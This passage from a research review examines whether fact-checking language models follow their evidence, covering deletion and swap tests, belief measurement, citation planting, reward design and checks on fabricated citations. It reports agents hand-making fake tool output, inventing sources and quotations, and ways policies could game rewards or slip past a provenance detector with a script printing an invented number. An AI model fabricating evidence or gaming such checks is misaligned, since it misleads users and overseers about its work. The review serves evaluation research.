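| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 56.2 | 32.2 | 52.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
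| Llama, REAL | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence is stronger than the later rounds support. Llama kept 52% of its SciFact accuracy after one deletion but only 7% after four. Most of the verdicts that survived the first round therefore changed after further deletions, as would happen if the model had first cited only part of the evidence and then found the rest. On FEVER, Gemini and Qwen also ended with almost none of their accuracy. Memory is a more plausible explanation for the 22% that GPT-4o-mini kept there and the 32% that Llama kept, since FEVER's claims concern popular Wikipedia pages.

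Most of the lost accuracy comes from models changing their verdicts to "not enough information" (NEI), rather than guessing by switching between "supported" and "refuted". Deng and colleagues found such switches in less than 3% of cases for every model they list.

### Why fine-tuning made the test result worse

Standard fine-tuning gave Llama the highest FEVER accuracy in the table, but losing the evidence then barely affected the model. High accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that a model uses its evidence. Memorized facts can't fully explain this result. The fine-tuning used only FEVER claims, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model the contents of scientific abstracts, yet the share of SciFact accuracy remaining after four rounds rose from 7% to 85%.

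A more likely cause is that the model stopped answering NEI after fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues excluded all NEI claims from their data, so standard fine-tuning included no cases where NEI was correct, and the model learned to choose between "supported" and "refuted" regardless of the evidence.

The model still chose correctly far more often than chance, so it must have had some information, possibly from memory, the claim's wording or evidence still in the document. On SciFact, the fine-tuned model initially cited only 43% of the gold sentences, so removing the cited ones left many in the document. The test shows that the model would give verdicts without the evidence it had cited, but not which of these sources it used.

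Veri-R1's training data included NEI claims, so training gave its policies an incentive to keep using that answer. The result is more worrying for training data where every claim has a definite verdict.

### What REAL changes

REAL stands for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning. It is supervised training, so the model imitates given answers instead of earning a reward. Each claim $c$ appears twice, once with the full set of sentences $S$ and once without the gold evidence $E^*$. In the first case the model learns to give the gold label $l^*$ and cite the gold evidence, and in the second to answer NEI and cite nothing. The loss adds the two:

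$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(l^*,E^*\mid c,S)\;-\;\log P(\text{NEI},\varnothing\mid c,S\setminus E^*)$$

If the annotations omit another sentence that proves the claim, the second example is mislabeled, and the model learns to answer NEI when given good evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models search each document for further evidence and added the sentences that a majority chose.

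Removing the examples that lack evidence lowered IS on FEVER from 99.1% to 10.8%. Removing the extra annotations left IS near 99%, but the model cited evidence less well on other datasets. On SciFact, the share of claims with the right verdict and at least one gold sentence fell from 84.9% to 67.4%.

On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, REAL reached 74.9% accuracy and standard fine-tuning 84.5%, a gap that the comparison with untrained models doesn't show. The REAL model probably answered NEI too readily when the evidence was scattered or indirect. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other. The tests also exclude NEI claims, so they don't measure whether REAL recognizes claims that the evidence really leaves open.

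Deng and colleagues also examined the models' activations as they removed sentences. The untrained model's activations moved towards those it produced when given only the claim, while the REAL model's stayed roughly the same. They interpret this as REAL preventing the model from falling back on memory. However, once a model answers NEI and cites nothing, the test has nothing more to delete. The model's input then stays the same in every later round, so its activations would too, whatever the model had learned.

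### Measuring beliefs before the evidence arrives

Removal tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew the model's verdict before it saw any evidence. PAVE, a test introduced by Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measures this first. PAVE collects ten verdicts on a claim from the model without giving it evidence. It classes the model as confident if all ten agree and as uncertain otherwise. Comparing the verdict with the gold label then gives four states: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain and right, and uncertain and wrong.

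PAVE next gives the model evidence that conflicts with its belief. If the model was wrong about a claim, it receives accurate evidence, and the correction rate is the share of these cases in which it changes to the right verdict. If the model was right, it receives false evidence, which GPT-4o made by replacing names in real evidence or rewriting its content. The persistence rate is the share of these cases in which the model keeps the right verdict.

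The table gives these rates, in per cent, for claims on which each model was confident. The claims come from fact-checkers, and the only verdicts are "supported" and "refuted".

| Model | Claims on which it was confident | Persistence against false evidence | Correction by accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.9 | 71.7 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.2 | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Phi-4 | 41.9 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
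| Qwen3-32B | 95.4 | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1 | 71.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.1 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Every model corrected fewer than half of its confident errors when given accurate evidence. This is strong evidence that prior beliefs affect verdicts, because a verifier that followed its evidence would have corrected nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3 corrected its uncertain errors more often than its confident ones, fixing 67.0% of them.

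The same models gave up correct beliefs quite easily. Llama abandoned 70% of its correct beliefs when given false evidence, but only 31% of its false beliefs when given accurate evidence. The two figures are not fully comparable, because GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the truth plainly, whereas real evidence can be indirect. Difficult or mislabelled claims are probably also overrepresented among those a model gets confidently wrong.

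A second part of PAVE uses 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. Sun and colleagues found that models accept evidence about new events more readily than evidence against a confident belief. But all 3,995 claims are true, so a model could also do well by answering "supported" whenever a claim comes with evidence.

The removal test and PAVE score reliance on memory differently. Deng and colleagues count a verdict that stays the same without its evidence as a failure, while Sun and colleagues count a correct verdict that stays the same despite false evidence as a success. Both can be reasonable, because a fact-checker should not change its verdict every time it sees false evidence, but it also should not present what it already believed as something it found in the evidence.

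### Swapping the evidence and keeping the claim

A matched swap keeps the claim's wording and replaces its evidence with a passage that calls for a different verdict, so any change in the verdict must come from the evidence. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) applied matched swaps to FEVER with two small models. One was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, trained further on 50,000 claims. The other was a four-layer model trained from scratch on the same claims.

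Their test uses a small added classifier to predict the verdict from the model's activations, averaged over either the evidence or the whole text, instead of using the verdict that the model writes. The table shows the percentage of ordinary claims the classifier got right, and the percentages of matched swaps after which it gave the new or the original verdict.

| Model | Activations used | Accuracy | New verdict after swap | Original verdict after swap |
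|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Evidence only | 44.1 | 45.8 | 23.4 |
| GPT-2 | Whole text | 83.6 | 34.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained from scratch | Evidence only | 44.0 | 42.2 | 31.0 |
| Trained from scratch | Whole text | 99.0 | 98.2 | 1.4 |

Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that a classifier that sees the claim relies on the claim's wording, while one that sees only the evidence is less accurate but more sensitive to its content. The GPT-2 results fit the first half of this argument. With the whole text, the classifier was right on 84% of ordinary claims but kept the original verdict more often than it adopted the new one.

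The second half is doubtful. The evidence comes before the claim in the input, and these models process text from left to right, so the activations over the evidence contain no information about the claim. A classifier using them has to guess the verdict without that information, so one would expect its 46% after a swap to be close to its ordinary accuracy of 44%.

The results for the model trained from scratch contradict the argument. Ananthula and Kumarappan say that this model learned the link between claims and labels almost perfectly. A classifier relying on that link would keep its original verdict when only the evidence changes, but this model did so in 1.4% of cases. It must have responded to the evidence or to something that changed with it.

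An accuracy of 99% is also suspiciously high for such a small model, since Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama reached 96% on FEVER with only two verdicts to choose from. Perhaps the passages for NEI claims, which have no gold evidence, were easy to recognize. The design is good, but these results don't settle how far fact-checking models follow the evidence. A more convincing version would change only the decisive detail, such as Hugh Dancy's nationality, and record the verdict the model writes.

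### Planting an answer in another document

The most quoted measurement of post-rationalization concerns citations in question answering. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Under this definition, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change a citation as long as the answer stays the same.

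They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer with citations. It received questions that people had asked online and five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question and cited passages for parts of its answer.
2. The researchers took a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document.
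3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the phrase appeared in the new answer, as it did in 63–70% of cases, they checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was chosen at random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had originally cited the document for something else. Wallat and colleagues interpret these citations as signs that the model matched words after deciding what to say, because a bare phrase does not support an answer.

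The abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure is how often the model cited the bait passage in the condition that most encouraged it, not the share of ordinary citations that were unfaithful. Some of those citations may also have been reasonable, since adding "Emperor penguin" to a passage that already discusses the largest penguins could make it look like proper support.

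A misplaced citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model might have taken its answer from the right passage and then attached the wrong citation. Command R+ is prone to this because its standard procedure writes the answer without citations, then writes it again with them. The procedure also selects relevant documents first, which may explain why the model rarely cited random ones.

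The closest later check is Khan and Bhuyan's search-agent test, which also planted words from an answer in an uncited passage. Citations moved for only 13–15% of sentences. The models, passages and planted text differed, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier figure of 57%, but it shows that the figure is not a general rate.

### What an unchanged verdict can mean

All these tests infer how a model reached its verdict from how it responds to changed evidence. Different ways of deciding can produce the same responses, which weakens the inference. Suppose five verifiers all answer "supported" to the Claire Danes claim and cite the two gold sentences. All five also learned during training that her husband, Hugh Dancy, is English. The table shows what each would answer if a test deleted the cited sentences, or changed the one about Dancy to call him an Irish actor.

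| How the verifier decides | Sentences deleted | Dancy made Irish |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the evidence | NEI | Refuted |
| Uses the evidence, and memory if there is none | Supported | Refuted |
| Uses memory, but answers NEI if no sentence fits the topic | NEI | Supported |
| Uses only memory | Supported | Supported |
| Weighs both, and trusts a confident memory over one odd sentence | Supported | Supported |

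Deletion gives the wrong result for the second and third verifiers. The second fails the test although its original verdict came from the evidence, because it had another way to reach the same verdict. The third verifier's verdict came from memory, but it passes because it needed the sentences only as a cue to answer. Training such as REAL could produce either the first verifier or the third, and the test scores would be the same either way.

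Changing the content separates these cases correctly, but it doesn't distinguish the fourth verifier from the fifth. The fifth behaves like a careful expert who notices that a source contradicts a well-known fact. It may have read the original sentences closely and become more confident because of them.

Redundant evidence also makes the result ambiguous. If another sentence gives Dancy's birthplace as a town in England, even the first verifier could still return "supported" after the deletion. The SciFact results suggest that repeated rounds of deletion help, though Deng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated deletion can't guarantee the removal of all the evidence.

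A better test would use PAVE's first step to select claims about which the model has no stable belief, then swap the evidence. The model can rely little on memory for these claims, so a verdict that doesn't reflect the changed evidence is a clear failure. But this selection excludes claims where the model already knows the answer, and post-rationalization is most likely on those. For the excluded claims, an unchanged verdict after a swap remains ambiguous, although a changed one is good evidence that the passage mattered.

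### Turning the tests into rewards

An intervention gives a reward more information to work with than the verdict and citations alone. The obvious approach is to run the policy twice, as REAL's training pairs do. It could earn one point for the right verdict with all the sentences $S$, and another for answering NEI after the deletion of its cited evidence $E$:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right verdict on }S]+\mathbf{1}[\text{NEI on }S\setminus E]$$

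This reward would encourage padding. The table shows what a policy would earn if it always gave the correct verdict for the sentences it could see. In this example, the claim is supported, and the document has ten sentences, two of which each prove the claim on its own.

| Cited sentences | Right verdict at first | NEI after deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence that proves the claim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
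| Both sentences that prove it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All ten sentences | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a document contains two separate proofs and the model cites only one, a deletion reward takes away a point because the other proof still supports the verdict. Citing the whole document avoids this loss, since deletion then leaves no evidence. SelfCite's reward, which also measured the effect of deleting citations, made the model's citations longer until its designers controlled for length. A deletion reward therefore needs a penalty for irrelevant citations, as does a reward based on gold evidence. It also needs a way to stop the policy from recognizing an edited document, for instance by a gap in the sentence numbers, and answering NEI for that reason alone.

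Graded rewards, such as the one in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, measure how much the evidence raises the probability of an answer or step. Suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability with the evidence divided by the probability without it. If the evidence raises the probability of the right verdict from 0.50 to 0.99, the reward is 0.68. If the probability was already 0.95, the reward for reaching 0.99 is 0.04, even if the model read the evidence carefully. Such a reward directs training towards evidence that the model can't replace from memory, which is useful when choosing searches.

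A policy can exploit the same formula by lowering the first probability, so that it appears unable to predict the answer when the evidence is hidden. Lowering that probability from 0.95 to 0.50 raises the reward from 0.04 to 0.68 without changing how the policy reaches its verdict when the evidence is visible. Taking the hidden-evidence probability from an earlier, frozen copy of the model would prevent this, but the comparison would become outdated as the policy learned.

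Vazhentsev and colleagues developed INTRA, a method that uses activations in a model's middle layers to estimate whether a claim is true. They suggest that checks like this, which don't retrieve evidence, could serve as rewards. In claim verification, such a reward would favor verdicts that agree with the model's memory, regardless of what the evidence contained.

Training on activations may also leave the written explanation unchanged. In another experiment, Ananthula and Kumarappan trained a model so that a classifier could predict facts about a piece of code from the model's activations, and the classifier eventually reached 98.6% accuracy. Given a sorting program, a model trained this way correctly labelled its speed but wrote that it "Computes the sum of a list". Poor explanations were expected because the code in the training data was deliberately paired with mismatched explanations,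 but even increasing the weight of the activation objective 10,000-fold did not improve them. Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend rewarding the text itself and then using interventions to check for reward hacking.

A swap reward would come closest to what designers want, because it favors verdicts that follow the content of the evidence. It requires altered passages with known verdicts, which a language model could write, as GPT-4o did for PAVE. But it would also train a policy to accept false evidence. In PAVE, models already abandoned between 28% and 70% of their confident, correct beliefs after reading false evidence, and a search agent on the open web will encounter pages written to mislead it. Limiting the swaps to claims on which the policy has no stable belief would reduce that risk, but it would do little to train how the policy uses evidence on familiar claims.

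## Fabricated evidence and checks on where it came from

Removing or swapping evidence only works if the evidence exists, but a model can cite evidence that nobody wrote or that it never retrieved. A program can often detect this by comparing the answer with a record of what the model's tools returned, but the right comparison depends on what the model made up.

### Four forms of fabrication

In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters tested four AI assistants on questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) collects examples of the assistants' mistakes. In one example, ChatGPT was asked whether Türkiye is in the EU and linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official EU policy of that name exists.

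Models also attribute invented evidence to real sources. When explaining a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the Unite union and the city council, but neither quotation was in the sources it cited. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Claude summarized Illingworth's paper as proof that poetry improves memory by 27%, although the study analysed poems from community workshops and did not examine memory.

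A model can also write its own search result. A program normally inserts the results between special markers, but a model that has seen many such results can write both the markers and a plausible passage between them. For the Claire Danes claim, it might write a "result" that calls Hugh Dancy an English actor and then cite it without any search having taken place. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues' *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent could not run the software a task required. The agent made results by hand to resemble the software's output, and admitted this in its own messages.

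Fabricated evidence is hardest to notice when it gives a correct value that does not appear in anything the model read. For example, a model might recall the AVeriTeC figure for US emissions in 2007 and cite a page that does not give it.

### Tracing values to their origin

Sediqin and colleagues looked for such values in the work of five AI agents on professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, which grades the finished output with a program. They used the saved record of each run:

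1. The reference answer, which the agent never saw, shows which values in the output to trace.
2. A program searches for each value in the output of commands the agent executed, in the prompt and the files it read, and in text it typed by hand.
3. A value found in executed output counts as derived. One that the agent only typed, or that appears nowhere, needs an explanation, as does one copied from the prompt when the task required a calculation.
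4. A model judge, GPT-5.5, votes three times on unclear cases. It clears values that the task allowed the agent to state directly, and a verdict against the agent needs a majority.

The table covers 97 tasks per agent. "Full passes" are runs to which the benchmark gave a passing score.

| Agent | Runs with untraceable answers | Share of all runs (%) | Full passes with untraceable answers | Runs without a verdict |
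|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 1 of 22 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 14.4 | 3 of 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 25.8 | 3 of 16 | 28 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 39.2 | 6 of 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 50.5 | 10 of 21 | 3 |

Of the 93 full passes, 23 had no traceable work behind them. The team checked all 63 verdicts against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, and all of them held. Rates for newer agents varied as widely, from 6.2% of runs for Claude Opus 5.5 to 43.3% for Grok 4.7. Rates were lower, at 4.5–12.1%, on a second benchmark where many outputs are code and there are few answer values to invent. An untraceable answer does not prove intent to cheat, and an agent may sometimes have worked out a value in its reasoning without running code.

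Sediqin and colleagues tested the detector by planting the reference answer in runs it had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 cases when nothing in the run had produced the value, but only 2 of 45 when executed code wrote it. The value was planted in both conditions, so the detector missed 43 of the 45 fabrications written by code. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. An agent can evade the check by running a one-line script that prints a number it made up. A claim verifier trained against a similar check might evade it by putting the number in a search query, if the search tool repeats queries in its response.

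### How often deployed systems invent citations

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems from 2025 cited in answers to 100 research questions. The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, although the abstract gives 53,090. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. If the archive had no copy, the program classed the address as invented.

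By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of a system's addresses were invented. The rate was 10.7% for the two "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Google's agent accounts for the difference, because it had the highest rate of all, 13.3%, and supplied most of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative, but the method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before the archive copied it.

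A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim, so checking that the source exists is not enough. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents and found that about 35 of them, or 0.7%, had invented identifiers. Of the citations that did exist, 15.9% did not support the claim they were attached to, although the model judge read only titles and abstracts and may have missed support further into a paper.

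The broadcasters' journalists judged whole answers, and according to Yezza and colleagues, they found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 responses. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31%, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary by the broadcasting association AIB. That figure includes missing and misleading attributions, so it is not a rate of fabrication.

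None of these audits shows that a training reward caused the fabrications, and audits of finished products seldom can. Rao and colleagues suggest that some agents blend patterns from the addresses they retrieve into new ones, but say they cannot verify this without access to the agents' internals. Models could also learn to write plausible addresses from ordinary text, before any reinforcement learning. Showing that the reward is the cause would require training copies of one model with different rewards, as Arunkumar and colleagues did to study padding.

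### Checks on origin

The most direct safeguard is to accept only citations that the search tool returned. The program running the rollout keeps its own log of every identifier and page the tool returns, and rejects any citation whose identifier is not in the log. This stops a policy from earning credit by guessing the title of a page it never retrieved. The research agent in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) keeps a similar list of addresses that its component agents verified. According to the paper's instructions for human annotators, a sentence in the final report may draw on a listed page's title, so a page can be on the list even if the model did not read it.

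The log is reliable only if the model cannot write to it. The program should therefore stop the model at the end of each query, run the search and insert the results itself. If the model writes the marker that opens a search result, the program can delete what follows or end the rollout without a reward. This is stricter than Veri-R1's one-point deduction.

For quotations, the program searches the logged copy of the cited page for the quoted words as one continuous piece of text. It must first standardize spacing and quotation marks, which often differ between a page and an answer. It must also set a minimum length for quotations, because a single common word would match almost any page. This check catches small changes as well as complete inventions. In one of the broadcasters' examples, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as speaking of a "stupid trade war", when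 he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." The check doesn't work for paraphrases and translations, which have no exact wording to match.

Checking that a cited page exists is useful when only the finished answer is available. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their own citations. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%, although by another count in the paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were still probably invented. The tool could not classify 10–20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

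Detectors can also mistake genuine citations for fabricated ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The revised version attributes that figure to errors in extracting and classifying the references, and estimates the true rate at about 0.14%. If used in training, a detector this inaccurate would mostly penalize genuine citations.

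The table shows what each check would catch, if the program compares citations with its own log.

| Fabrication | Identifier is in the log | Program blocks model-written results | Quotation matches the logged page | Page exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Invented quotation from a retrieved page | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Model-written search result | Caught if it names a page not in the log | Caught | Caught | Caught if it names no real page |
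| Correct value from memory, with a retrieved page cited | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the model must quote the value | Missed |

### GopherCite: quotations that had to be exact

A designer can also prevent false quotations instead of detecting them. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this with GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite wrote an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. While it wrote the quotation, a program allowed only words that continued an exact passage in the retrieved text. Without this restriction, and after a short period of training on good examples, its quotations were exact about 75% of the time.

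Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions wrote many candidate answers and returned the one a reward model scored highest. Their answers passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation.

Exact quotation alone contributed little to this. When Menick and colleagues gave a model only a few examples in its prompt and restricted it to exact quotations, its answers to the explanatory questions passed 20.7% of the time. When a program chose the evidence by its word overlap with the answer, the pass rate was 42.1%. Most of the later improvement came from training on human ratings and choosing among candidates.

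The design also allowed selective quotation. The reward model received the chosen quotation but not the rest of the document, so it could not penalize GopherCite for omitting a sentence that changed the meaning. GopherCite also wrote its answer before the quotation, so it could choose a passage to fit that answer. The documents were already in its context and may still have shaped the answer, but Menick and colleagues state that their method does not try to guarantee faithfulness.

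An answer can be false even if it quotes its source exactly. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported. On a set of questions designed to provoke such mistakes, the answers from one version of GopherCite were plausible and supported 59.3% of the time but truthful and informative only 22.2% of the time.

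### Quoted findings on fixed evidence

A design from November 2026 adds a second reader. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested it on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim came with a packet of usually eight passages, which mixed its gold evidence with evidence for other claims. Their procedure, called the Tribunal, has four steps:

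1. Two models separately propose findings for or against the claim, each with quotations from the packet.
2. A program drops any quotation that is not an exact, continuous part of the passage it cites, or that has fewer than two words or eight characters.
3. An auditor model reads the remaining quotations without knowing which side they are meant to support, and decides whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither.
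4. The program accepts a finding if the auditor agrees with the proposer and several rules on scope and numbers are met. It derives the verdict from the accepted findings, or abstains if there are none.

The team compared the Tribunal with a single model that reads the packet and gives a verdict, and with a vote over five such readings. In a second condition, they withheld the gold evidence and left only passages written for other claims. "Decided" means any verdict other than NEI or abstention. An abstention counts as correct when the gold label is NEI.

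| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were correct (%) | Decided with gold evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, 9B model | 186 | 203 | 75 | 43 |
| One reading, 27B model | 156 | 146 | 81 | 21 |
| Vote of five, 9B model | 196 | 212 | 77 | – |
| Tribunal, 9B model | 164 | 166 | 78 | 38 |
| Tribunal, 9B model with 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 79 | 25 |

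Requiring quotations did not make the decided verdicts clearly more accurate. The Tribunal got fewer claims right than a single reading by the same model, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims. When its decided verdicts replaced those of the single reading, the combination got 195 right, about the same as the vote of five. The Tribunal does add a record that a person can inspect. No version of it omitted the quotation check, so the results do not show how much that check contributed. The passages were also short answers written by annotators, which are easier to quote exactly than real web pages.

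With the gold evidence withheld, the 9B Tribunal still decided 38 claims, each with a genuine quotation. One was the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both proposers quoted a passage about a prank website, React 365, and an unrelated news story, and the 9B auditor accepted it as proof that the claim was false. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation. Of the 9B Tribunal's 38 verdicts, 28 matched the gold label. Some of the passages may have been relevant, and in other cases the models may have recognized the claim and accepted whatever quotation was available.

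### What an exact quotation leaves open

In the broadcasters' test, one of ChatGPT's answers used a real figure in a misleading way. It said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which implies a share of 11%. According to the source, only 29 of those events had enough data to judge, so the share was 25 of 29, or 86%.

Suppose a claim verifier is checking whether climate change intensified most of the events that had enough data. It quotes a sentence giving the figures 25 and 219, omits the next sentence about the 29, and answers "refuted". The citation passes every check on origin because the page exists, the search tool returned it and the quotation is exact, but omitting the next sentence has reversed the verdict. If the claim were about how many people the events killed, the same quotation would still be genuine but irrelevant.

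Quoting both sentences would fix the selective quotation, and the correct verdict would then be "supported". But a model that had seen the study in training could have reached that verdict first and then used the quotes to justify it. A log can show that the passage was in the model's context, but not that the verdict depended on it.
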